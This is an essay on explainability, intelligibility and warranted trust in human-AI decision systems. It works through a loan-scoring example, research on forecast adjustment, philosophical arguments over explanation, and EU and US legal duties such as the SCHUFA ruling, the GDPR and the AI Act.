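# Explainability, intelligibility and warranted trust in human-AI decision systems

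## What the person in a hybrid decision system has to do

In a hybrid decision system, a model produces a score, a recommendation or a text, and a person makes or confirms the decision. The model is a computer program that has learned from past cases to turn an input, such as a loan application or a medical scan, into an output. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on such systems, lists medicine, finance and law as fields where models advise experts without replacing them. Its running example is an online forum where software flags messages that may contain hate speech or come from someone at risk of self-harm, and a human moderator agrees or disagrees with each flag.

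People and models tend to fail on different cases, so a pairing could in principle do better than either alone. European law also restricts decisions that seriously affect someone when no human takes part. Both reasons for keeping a person in the system depend on her being able to judge the model's output. Often the model is opaque, meaning that she cannot trace how it got from its input to its output. This raises the question of whether she needs a full explanation of the model to do her job, or an output that she can understand and check, from a system with a good record.

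### A score of 0.32

A loan officer, for example, must grant or refuse an application for a 10,000-euro loan. Her screen shows the applicant's details and a default probability of 0.32, a model's estimate of the chance that the applicant will fail to repay.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the scoring tool of SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with estimates of their clients' creditworthiness. A bank employee formally took each credit decision. According to *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), however, employees never contested the score, and the Court concluded that their intervention was not meaningful and that the score amounted to a fully automated decision. Whether a decision counts as fully automated therefore depends on what the person at the end of the process does, and not only on her presence.

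Barot's review for LINC, the laboratory of the French data protection authority (CNIL), divides the person's work into two subtasks, understanding the output and evaluating it.

To understand a score of 0.32, the officer needs to know that the scale runs from 0 to 1 and that higher is worse, whereas on many credit scores higher is better. She also needs to know what counts as a default, over what period, and whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they agree with observed frequencies. If they are, about 32 of every 100 applicants with this score will default.

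The officer also needs to know the threshold, the score above which the bank refuses a loan. Suppose the bank earns 1,500 euros on a loan of this size when the customer repays and loses 4,500 when the customer defaults. Lending breaks even when the probability of default, p, satisfies (1 − p) × 1,500 = p × 4,500, which gives p = 0.25. At 0.32, the bank can expect to lose 420 euros on the loan (0.68 × 1,500 − 0.32 × 4,500). A page of instructions could have told the officer what the score means and what the bank would normally do with it.

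To evaluate the number, the loan officer has to judge whether 0.32 is right for this applicant, which she can't look up in a page of instructions. Punzi and colleagues write the overseer's job as a function that returns either accept or reject. In its most general form, the function takes the input data, the model's prediction, the person's own expertise and the model itself. They add that in many cases the person has no access to the model or doesn't take it into consideration, so the function takes only the first three. The loan officer likewise has only the file, the score and her experience.

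### Why checking a score is hard

According to Barot, a bare score is hard to evaluate because, in most cases, the officer would have to reproduce the inference behind it to judge it well enough to propose a better one. In a toy example, the model starts every applicant at −2.0, adds 0.65 for this applicant's debts, and adds 0.3 for each late payment on record. With two late payments the total is −0.75, which the standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^0.75), converts to a probability of 0.32. The officer then notices that both late payments belong to another customer with the same name. She removes them and redoes the inference with a pocket calculator, getting a total of −1.35 and a probability of 0.21. This is below the threshold, so she grants the loan.

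If the model uses several hundred interacting inputs, she can no longer check its inference. She can still spot late payments recorded in error and, if the bank lets her, correct the file and run the model again. A person may therefore be able to check a model's inputs even when its inference is too complex to check.

The officer cannot handle a fact this way if the model has no input for it. Suppose the applicant has just signed a contract for a much better paid job. How far this should move the score of 0.32 depends on what produced it. The new job matters a great deal if the score came mostly from low income, but it may matter little if the score came from a past bankruptcy. Without some idea of which it was, the officer is right to correct the score but can only guess by how much.

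Waiting for the outcome does little to show whether a predicted risk was correct. A default is compatible with a predicted risk of either 0.32 or 0.10, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have defaulted. Errors in text can also be hard to detect. Barot points to text-generating systems that insert an invented name or fact into an otherwise coherent passage, where it looks as plausible as the rest. Even the seemingly minimal requirement that an overseer reject obvious errors is therefore unrealistic for some outputs.

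### What forecasters did with good forecasts

Sales forecasters have faced a version of the officer's problem for decades. A product's sales often follow a regular pattern that occasional promotions disrupt. Statistical methods extrapolate the pattern well, but promotions may be too rare for a reliable estimate of their effect, so a person who knows about a promotion can add information that the statistical forecast lacks. In *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, Goodwin and Fildes (1999) tested how people combine statistical forecasts with their knowledge of such events. They varied the complexity of the sales pattern and the noise around it, how noticeable and how predictive the cue about the special event was, and whether and in what form participants saw a statistical forecast.

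Having the forecast improved people's judgment under some conditions, but their use of it was still far from optimal. They changed highly reliable forecasts and ignored forecasts that would have been an ideal baseline for an adjustment. In the bank, the officer would be making the same mistakes by changing the score of an ordinary applicant about whom she knows nothing special, and by ignoring the 0.32 for the applicant with the new job and estimating from scratch. Telling her to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would not correct both mistakes.

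Barot reads the experiment as evidence of distrust and blames the format, arguing that a score or percentage is hard to contest, so people who cannot interpret it mostly ignore it. That may well be part of the explanation, but a follow-up by one of the two experimenters suggests that it is not all of it. Goodwin (2000) tried three simple changes to the procedure: making the statistical forecast the default, so that people had to ask explicitly to change it; requiring them to record a reason for any change; or asking them to adjust the forecast instead of making a new one. The default and the recorded reason both led to better use of the forecasts and better accuracy, while asking for adjustments worked less well. None of these changes involved explaining the forecasting method, so at least some of the misuse came from how the task was set up and could be reduced by changing the set-up.

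People can sometimes improve a model's output by adjusting it. The field study *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies, whose planners adjusted computer forecasts to allow for exceptional circumstances. In three of the companies, the adjustments raised accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it, and upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. One plausible explanation is that planners made large changes when they knew something definite and small ones out of habit. If the same is true of credit decisions, the officer helps most on the few files where she knows an important fact that the model lacks.

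Planners still review and adjust computer forecasts in this way. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes having an agent built on a large language model (LLM) make the adjustments. The agent may revise the forecast only through constrained actions backed by evidence. This requirement for evidence closely resembles Goodwin's recorded reason, except that it applies to software rather than a planner.

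The forecasting experiments mostly show people changing good advice too much or relying on it too little. Barot's review also cites studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The SCHUFA case looks like an example of this bias.

### Where opacity comes from

The officer may be unable to trace the score for different reasons. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as those used for credit scoring and loan qualification. The first is secrecy, where a company or state deliberately withholds how its system works. The second is technical illiteracy, where a person can't understand the code and formulas because they never learned to read them. The third arises from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to operate to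 be useful, and it affects even an engineer with full access and the right training.

The remedy for opacity depends on whether it comes from secrecy, technical illiteracy or the scale of the model. Disclosure addresses secrecy, though perhaps only disclosure to an auditor under a duty of confidence. Training or plainer documentation addresses illiteracy. None of these helps with scale, where the options are to use a smaller model, accept an approximate account of the large one, or stop trying to trace individual outputs and look for other grounds to rely on them.

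People easily mix these up in credit scoring. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that FICO, an American credit scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, the form of the toy model above, and cites interpretability as one reason. If an officer cannot trace such a score, the cause is probably secrecy or a lack of training, and her bank would gain little from buying software that explains neural networks. Lipton also argues, however, that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

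### The vocabulary

An *explanation* is an account of why a model gave a particular output, or of how it works in general. For example, "mainly because of two late payments" explains one score, and the list of points in the toy model explains all of them. *Explainability* is the degree to which anyone can explain a model's outputs in either way.

*Intelligibility* is the degree to which a given person can say what an output means and predict how it would change with the input, so it varies from person to person. Explainability does not ensure it, because a complete account of a model may run to thousands of pages and not help the officer understand the output. A colleague who has seen a few hundred scores may predict quite well how one more late payment would change a score, even though nobody has explained the model to him.

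*Trust* is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will do its job well enough to depend on. It is warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness for a stated use causes it. *Reliance* is the observable act of following the model's advice, and it is appropriate when the person follows advice that is right and rejects advice that is wrong. A person can have one without the other. For example, a loan officer who thinks little of the score may still follow it, because she would be held responsible if she granted a loan against the model's advice and the borrower defaulted.

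*Credibility* has two meanings that a buyer should keep apart. Perceived credibility is how believable a person finds an output or its source, whether or not it is right. Two decimal places and a well-designed screen may make a loan applicant's score of 0.32 more believable. Credibility evidence is the test results and records that support relying on the model for a stated use, such as a count of how many past applicants with scores near 0.32 later defaulted.

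Researchers do not keep to these meanings and often use "interpretable", "explainable" and "intelligible" interchangeably. Lipton found that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning, although many papers described their models as interpretable. Some authors equated it with intelligibility, or understanding how a model works. That could mean that a person can take in the whole model at once, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known mathematical properties. Other authors used the word for explanations produced after the fact, which may give useful information about a prediction without revealing the mechanism that produced it. A buyer therefore learns very little when a vendor calls a product interpretable without specifying who can do what with it.

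"Trust" was no better defined. Lipton says it could mean confidence that the model will perform well, ease with a model one understands, confidence that the model will serve its real purpose and not just the one it was trained for, or comfort with handing over control.

### The choice for designers and buyers

Someone who builds or buys a hybrid decision system can try to explain the model in full, so that the officer can follow its inference and correct it. Alternatively, they can focus on providing outputs she understands and credibility evidence that shows when those outputs deserve her trust.

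The case of the applicant with the new job is a reason to provide explanations, since the officer can't know how far to move the 0.32 without some account of where it came from. Another is Lipton's more general observation that people ask for interpretability when a model's test scores leave out something they care about. His example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. Someone may trust its predictions to be accurate and still not trust it to allow for racial bias in its training data.

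Lipton remarks that if trust means only confidence in performance, a sufficiently accurate model would be demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. Human experts cannot show how their brains work either, but what they say about their decisions can still be useful. Barot holds that users can find guidance without opening the black box, from what the developer knows about the model's behaviour: its limitations, how it was tested before deployment, its margins of error and the tasks it does badly.

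Much of the disagreement is about whether evidence about many applicants can settle a question about one. The officer can learn from the count of past defaults near 0.32 how often such applicants fail to repay, but not whether this applicant is like them in the respects that matter. Lipton's remarks on handing over control are relevant here. If a model goes wrong mostly on cases that people also get wrong, little is lost by leaving the decision to it. If it goes wrong on cases that people would get right, supervision is still valuable, but only as long as the supervisor can tell which cases those are. A track record broken down by type of applicant might help the officer do that, as might a full explanation if she can use it in the time she has for each file.

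## Deciding whether a full explanation is needed

Most of the debate over whether people may rely on opaque models for serious decisions has taken place in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no movement towards one. Two authors came up repeatedly. London puts a model's accuracy above its explainability, while Floridi would add explainability to the four established principles of biomedical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice). Writing out the premises of each argument helps, since people who reject the same conclusion may reject different premises.

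### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London's case against requiring explanations runs roughly as follows.

1. Doctors rightly use treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, once trials have shown that they work.
2. A well-tested opaque model is in the same position as such a treatment.
3. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests.
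4. So where people know little about the underlying causes, they should not put explainability ahead of accuracy.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Doctors prescribe lithium, paracetamol and metformin, and surgeons perform gastric bypasses, without a complete explanation of how any of these treatments works.

Critics mostly attack premise 2. One objection is that a drug's trial results usually hold in other hospitals, whereas a model's may not. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting in a Thai hospital produced many images that it could not grade. Blackman and Veerapen answer that disclosing a model's data and testing would reveal such weaknesses, and that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong output. They seem to be right about this case, because explaining how the model weighed the pixels would not have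 fixed the problem with the images.

Another objection is that a doctor may not know how lithium works, but she knows why she is prescribing it to this patient. She can say that she would have decided otherwise if the trials had included very few people of the patient's age. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can compare the patient with the model's training data in the same way. From that comparison she can learn whether the model's record applies to the patient, but not why the model classed the patient as ill. The drug analogy therefore applies when we don't know how something in the world works, but not when we don't know why a decision was made. A loan officer can do without a theory of why people default, but an applicant who asks why the bank refused her is asking for the reason for its decision.

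In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) accepts the analogy on two conditions. Nobody needs to explain how a pill works if people can justifiably trust it and know when to take it and when not to. Many opaque models fail the second condition. A vendor could partly meet it by testing for the equivalent of contraindications, such as a very short credit history, and telling the bank not to use the score for the applicants affected.

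Blackman and Veerapen support something close to premise 3 with a mathematical argument. The models that could do a job and that people can explain are a subset of all the models that could do it, so the most accurate model in the subset cannot be more accurate than the most accurate model overall. A rule that permits only explainable models can therefore never raise the best achievable accuracy, and may lower it.

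The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show how large the loss is, or whether there is any. Rudin, a computer scientist, denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. The inequality also compares models only by A, which measures the model's performance on its own. If D(m) is the quality of the decisions people make with model m, the same inequality holds for D, but the model with the highest D may be in E even when the model with the highest A is not.

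### Accurate models and poor decisions

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, starts from this gap between A and D. He assumes for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and argues for explanation on that basis.

1. A decision procedure is justified if it leads to the right outcome often enough.
2. Where a person makes the final decision, an accurate model improves outcomes only if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, and if someone can correct the errors that get through.
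3. People do this badly when they have only an output and an accuracy figure.
4. Explanations would help them do it better.
5. So anyone who cares about outcomes has a reason to want explanations.

For premise 3, Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, first alone and then with advice from a model that was 86% accurate. After advice without explanations, their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. Buijsman attributes this to participants keeping their first answer in 72% of disagreements. That can't fully explain the drop, because keeping a first answer doesn't change accuracy, and switching at random in the other 28% should have raised it by about eight points. Either people switched in the wrong cases or the advice they saw was less accurate than 86%.

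Other people rely on a model too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with help from a model. Recruiters with an 85% accurate model did worse, and spent less time and effort, than those with a 75% accurate one.

Premise 4 is the weak one. Buijsman acknowledges that in several experiments people used a model little or no better when shown which inputs had mattered most, or what change would have altered the output. He replies that these participants were also no better at predicting the model's outputs, so the explanations had not made them understand it, and the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of real understanding. This is a fair reading, but it leaves only a handful of studies to support premise 4. In two of them, researchers designed explanations that made the particular task easier to check, and people relied less on wrong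 advice. In another, Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied either answers alone or answers with explanations. People given answers alone did better at first, but they kept relying on the chatbot after it became less accurate.

The best reply to Buijsman is that poor oversight may have simpler remedies, such as having people record their reasons, which helped Goodwin's forecasters. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque model leads to better final decisions despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain. A buyer who accepts his reasoning should therefore ask the vendor how well people make decisions using the product, both with and without its explanations.

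### Whether people are any less opaque

Human decision-makers are often opaque too, and some philosophers think this undermines the demand for explanation. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in order to attack it:

1. Opaque models are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent.
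3. So the complaint is a mistake.

Hill attributes the argument to Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), but their own summary in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* is more guarded. They call transparency and explainability important, but worry that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and so hold automated ones to an unrealistic standard. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, Bonezzi and colleagues offer a similar psychological explanation, that people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

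Even if premise 1 is true, premise 2 does not follow from it. If judges and recruiters are as opaque as the software, one could equally conclude that both should give better explanations.

Machines also fail differently from people, which is a reason to ask more of them. When a loan officer refuses an application, her colleagues ask for her reasons, not for an account of how her brain produced them. But a scoring program may go wrong because it reads a blank income field as zero income. Explaining the score in terms of the applicant's merits would not reveal this fault, so someone has to examine the design. The fault will also recur on every application with a blank income field, whereas an officer's odd habits affect only the applications she handles. These differences justify a higher standard for finding faults, but they do not show that every user needs a design-level explanation of every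 output.

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) defends a double standard for doctors and AI systems after something has gone wrong. People can question a doctor about her reasoning, however imperfect it was, but some systems are designed in a way that makes an equivalent inquiry impossible. In the paper's invented example, a triage system classes a 58-year-old woman with mild confusion as at low risk of sepsis, and hours later she goes into septic shock. The system gave great weight to a fast heartbeat, but she had been taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart. The hospital cannot find out why the system discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the system works.

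The example conflates the vendor's secrecy with the model's opacity. A contract clause requiring disclosure could remedy the secrecy. Only what remained unexplained after full disclosure would be a reason to object to opaque models themselves.

### Contesting a decision and planning around it

People affected by a decision also have a claim to an explanation, separate from that of the person who uses the model, and their claim does not depend on outcomes.

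1. People should be able to pursue their aims under the rules that govern them, and to challenge mistaken or unfair decisions about themselves.
2. To plan, they need to know what would change a decision, and to dispute its reasoning they need to know what the reasoning was.
3. The output of an opaque model tells them neither.
4. So whoever uses such a model owes them an explanation, even if its decisions are as good as any alternative's.

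Buijsman collects several versions of this argument. Vredenburgh (2022) speaks of a right to informed self-advocacy, which includes planning ahead and holding others to account afterwards. Vaassen (2022) appeals to people's ability to shape their own lives. Lazar (2024) argues that those who use these systems gain power over others and owe them a justification even when they use that power well.

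Some complaints can be settled without an explanation of the model. If two late payments on an applicant's file belong to someone else, she only needs to see the file. But if the payments are hers and she missed them while she was in hospital, her objection is to what the bank inferred from them, so she needs to know how much they counted.

One reply is that the bank can be open about its system without explaining individual outputs. It could publish what the model is meant to predict, how accurate it is, what biases testers have found and how often staff overrule it. Buijsman, who has proposed a scheme of this kind, thinks it gives people a good basis for opposing a system's use or demanding changes to it. He also concedes that it gives the woman who was in hospital little help with her own refusal.

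Another reply, from Blackman and Veerapen, is that supporters of explanation often treat an opaque model as if it made the decisions alone. When a person decides with the model's help, someone affected can ask her for reasons and appeal against them. This works if she has reasons of her own, but a client who asked a bank employee in the SCHUFA case would presumably have learned only that the score was bad.

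### Who should receive the explanation

Robbins (2019) holds that explanations are for decision-makers only. Their purpose is to keep a person in control, able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the algorithm's recommendation. He argues that an applicant who learns she was refused because her debts were too high relative to her income usually lacks the knowledge to judge whether that was a good reason.

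Cheon replies that this shows only that an explanation may not be enough for the applicant, who may still need one. She can take it to a debt adviser, for example, or pay off part of the debt before applying again. On Cheon's view, decision-makers and decision-recipients need explanations for different reasons. Decision-makers need them for their autonomy, because a doctor who cannot tell when to rely on a diagnostic model has lost some control over the diagnosis and can hardly be accountable for it to her patient. Decision-recipients, the people affected by the decision, need explanations so that their trust is warranted.

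Cheon treats explanation as a prima facie duty, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it. Accuracy may outweigh it in a diagnosis, and speed in an emergency. An employer may also have to withhold details that would reveal an applicant's private information.

The claim about trust is the more disputable part of the division. Cheon argues that recipients expect a fair process, and that nobody can tell whether an opaque process is fair. Krishnan (2020), whom Buijsman discusses, denies the second claim, because people can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes without examining how the model works. For instance, a bank can compare refusals and defaults across groups of applicants. This can reveal a pattern of unfairness, but it can't show an applicant that the bank refused her for a relevant reason. Without explanations, recipients therefore have good grounds to trust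 the system as a whole, but weaker grounds to trust its decisions about them individually.

### Trust without checking

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) argues that explanations give users no good reason to trust a product, though vendors often promise that explanations will make users trust it.

1. To trust a system in the full sense is to believe that it is trustworthy and, because of that belief, to rely on it with little or no monitoring.
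2. So explanations add to warranted trust only if they justify both the belief and the reduction in monitoring.
3. What justifies the belief is evidence that the system is reliable, which testers can obtain without explanations.
4. Studying an explanation to see whether an output is sound is itself a form of monitoring.
5. So explanations do not add to a user's warranted trust in the system.

Ferrario and Loi agree that developers can produce a better model by using explanations to find and repair faults, but they argue that the user's reason to trust the repaired model is that it did well in tests. They also consider it a mistake to regard an explainable model tested on little data as safer than an opaque one that has succeeded on a much larger, more varied set of cases.

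The argument depends heavily on premise 1. In everyday speech, one can trust a colleague and still read her drafts. An explanation that repeatedly turns out to be sensible might reasonably strengthen this looser kind of trust. The argument is therefore best taken as a warning about one kind of trust, where an officer stops checking scores because each comes with a list of reasons, even though the list is itself something to check and doesn't justify checking less.

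The situation is different when members of the public are the ones deciding whether to trust. A patient relies on a doctor who uses a model, so he cares how reliable the two are together. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a model about a skin lesion, though he knows the model is on average more accurate than doctors with his level of experience. He calls up an image highlighting the pixels that contributed most to the model's output, finds that they lie far from the lesion, and follows his own judgment. The patient has more reason to trust the doctor and model together because the doctor doesn't trust the model completely.

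Ferrario and Loi add that patients can rarely see test results for a particular doctor using a particular model, so the availability of explanations can stand in for that evidence. This works only if explanations help doctors catch errors, which they present as plausible but leave to experiments to test. The dermatologist also needs a faithful image, one that matches what the model actually computed. If the image highlights pixels the model didn't rely on, he has overruled a more accurate model for no reason.

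Ferrario and Loi thus share Cheon's concern with the trust of the people affected, but in their example the doctor reads the explanation and the patient never sees it. On this view, a clinic concerned with patients' trust should spend its effort on explanations for doctors. The patient may still want his own explanation to contest the diagnosis or plan around it.

### Explanations that are partly false

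On one view, an explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful, because a simplified account can give real understanding even though parts of it are false. Physics students, for example, still learn something about how balls roll from equations that leave out friction. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, applies this view to explanations produced after the fact by approximating an opaque model. It argues that these approximations can improve users' understanding of how the model behaves, make clinicians who work with it more accurate, and help them justify their decisions.

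Whether a simplification misleads depends on what someone uses it for. Suppose the bank has a large opaque model, and the officer's screen summarises it with the toy formula from earlier, which adds 0.3 for each late payment. The large model actually adds 0.1 for the first late payment and 0.5 for the second. The summary is wrong about each payment, but the model and the summary both add 0.6 in total, so they give this applicant the same score of 0.32.

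If both payments belong to someone else, correcting the file lowers the score to 0.21 according to both the summary and the model. If only one does, the summary predicts 0.26, which is still above the bank's threshold of 0.25, but the model would return 0.22. In the second case, an officer who trusted the summary would tell the applicant that a correction could not change the result, and she would lose a loan she should have received under the bank's rule.

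The bank can check for such errors before anyone uses the summary. It should list the questions that officers and applicants will use the summary to answer, alter some files to match those questions, run the real model on them, and count how often the summary predicts the wrong decision. Testing files near the threshold is especially useful because a small error there can change the result.

A summary can pass this test and still mislead by omission. Suppose 0.05 of the total came from the applicant's postcode, and the summary included that in the starting value. Removing it would lower the score only from 0.32 to 0.31, so the summary would predict most decisions well, but it would be useless to someone who wanted to know whether the bank was penalising a neighbourhood.

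Ibrahim and Hudson warn that widely used approximation methods can be unstable or unfaithful to the model, and that clinicians may mistake the approximation for the model's real computation. They think a meaningful explanation need not be complete, but should include the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the limits of the model's reliability for patients like the one being treated. The last item is credibility evidence, so these advocates of explanation also want part of what the other side offers.

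### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, and that they can do this even with an opaque model if its role is changed. One system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who can explain it entirely by test results she understands. At a health insurer, a model pays out claims that score well and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without using the model. Every customer whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

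A bank could copy the insurer by letting the model grant the clearly safe loans and having officers decide the others without seeing a score. But the officers would lose the model's help on the difficult files, where it might be better than they are. They would also know that every file they receive has failed to get automatic approval, which may prejudice them against it. Outcomes could be worse than with a visible score, and the bank would have to compare outcomes under both arrangements to find out.

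Where the model must stay close to the decision, the amount of explanation can vary with the stakes. Ibrahim and Hudson would ask for little explanation from software that predicts missed appointments and the most from software used in emergency triage. They would also consider whether someone can reverse the decision, how free the user is to depart from the output, and how vulnerable the affected people are.

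The kind of explanation needed depends on its purpose. Developers can diagnose some faults from patterns in the outputs alone, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. For subtler faults, they may need to know which internal parts of the model produced the behaviour. People who want to learn about the world from a model need something more, because even an entirely faithful explanation describes only the model. For example, one model treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia because its data reflected the intensive care that hospitals gave asthmatic patients. A reader without medical knowledge could have drawn a dangerous conclusion.

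| Purpose | Who needs the explanation | What it must provide | What else the purpose requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developers and auditors | A faithful account of what produced the faulty outputs, in technical terms if necessary | Access to the model and data, and fresh tests after each repair |
| Overseeing | The person who makes or confirms the decision | Enough about this output to check it against what she knows, in the time she has | Evidence of where the model fails, and authority to overrule it |
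| Contesting | The person whom the decision affects, or an adviser | The facts used, how they counted, and which changes would alter the result | Someone who can hear the objection and change the decision |
| Learning | Researchers and practitioners | A faithful account of the patterns the model has found | Knowledge of the field, and separate studies to test whether a pattern is causal |

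## Meeting legal duties of explanation and human review

When a bank in the European Union refuses a loan, the applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. The two most important laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring systems.

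Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

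In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it much less likely that a lender falls outside both articles just because its loan officers make the final decision.

### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

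In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. The Court reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a probability, and that scoring is automated profiling. It also found that the score significantly affected people, because banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was poor.

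The CJEU relied on how strongly the lender's decision depended on the score, not, as Barot's summary suggests, on shortcomings in what the bank's employees did. Having an officer sign each refusal therefore gives a bank little protection. A bank can gauge its legal risk by counting how often its officers grant loans to applicants whose scores fail to meet the threshold. The Court gave no percentage, but a bank whose officers almost never do so is in much the same position as SCHUFA's customers.

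The Court also worried that neither company would explain the score. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would generally lack the information to do so. This problem does not arise when a bank runs its own model, so it is less certain that the ruling covers in-house scores, although the reasoning about a determining role would apply to them equally well.

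### What counts as meaningful information

The Court turned to the content of the explanation in a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An operator refused the contract to a woman, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

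An Austrian court appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

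The CJEU set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Merely sending her a complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The agency cannot argue that its calculations are too complex to explain. The Court based these requirements on the purpose of the right, which is to let people state their view and contest the decision. They cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

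The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the toy example, the bank could tell the applicant with two late payments that it used her debts and her payment record, and that it would still have refused her with one late payment but would have granted the loan with none. She would learn far more from this than from the formula. The bank can work out these alternative results by running the model on altered copies of her file, even if nobody can trace the model's inference.

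The bank must still describe what was "actually applied". An explanation taken from a simplified summary of the model could be false on the point that matters to the applicant. She must also be able to understand which of her personal data the bank used. If the bank used her postcode, a letter that mentioned only late payments would leave out something she was entitled to know. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the favourable result it had reported to CK and the one that led to the refusal.

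A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision solely by claiming trade secrecy. If it considers the information secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business secret. A bank that buys credit scores should therefore make sure its contract requires the vendor to cooperate when an authority or court needs the information.

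### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender cannot say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

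The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to be factors the scoring system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice giving "late payments" as a reason could satisfy the American rule without telling her that removing one of her two late payments would have made no difference. The European standard would probably require more.

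The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on lenders that use complex algorithms. It took the position that these lenders must still give specific reasons, and may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it is not the real one. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm a circular's status before citing it. Withdrawing a circular does not remove the duty, which is set by the statute and the regulation.

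### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, such as banks, who use it. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances in which using it may create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical means of explaining outputs. Most of this information describes how the system behaves and performs, so a provider could supply much of it for an opaque model.

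Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not prevent the bias, so a bank should not treat a warning in the training material as proof of effective oversight.

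Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when it makes a significant decision affecting them on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if an officer exercises real judgment. The deployer must explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it will probably be used mainly in cases outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

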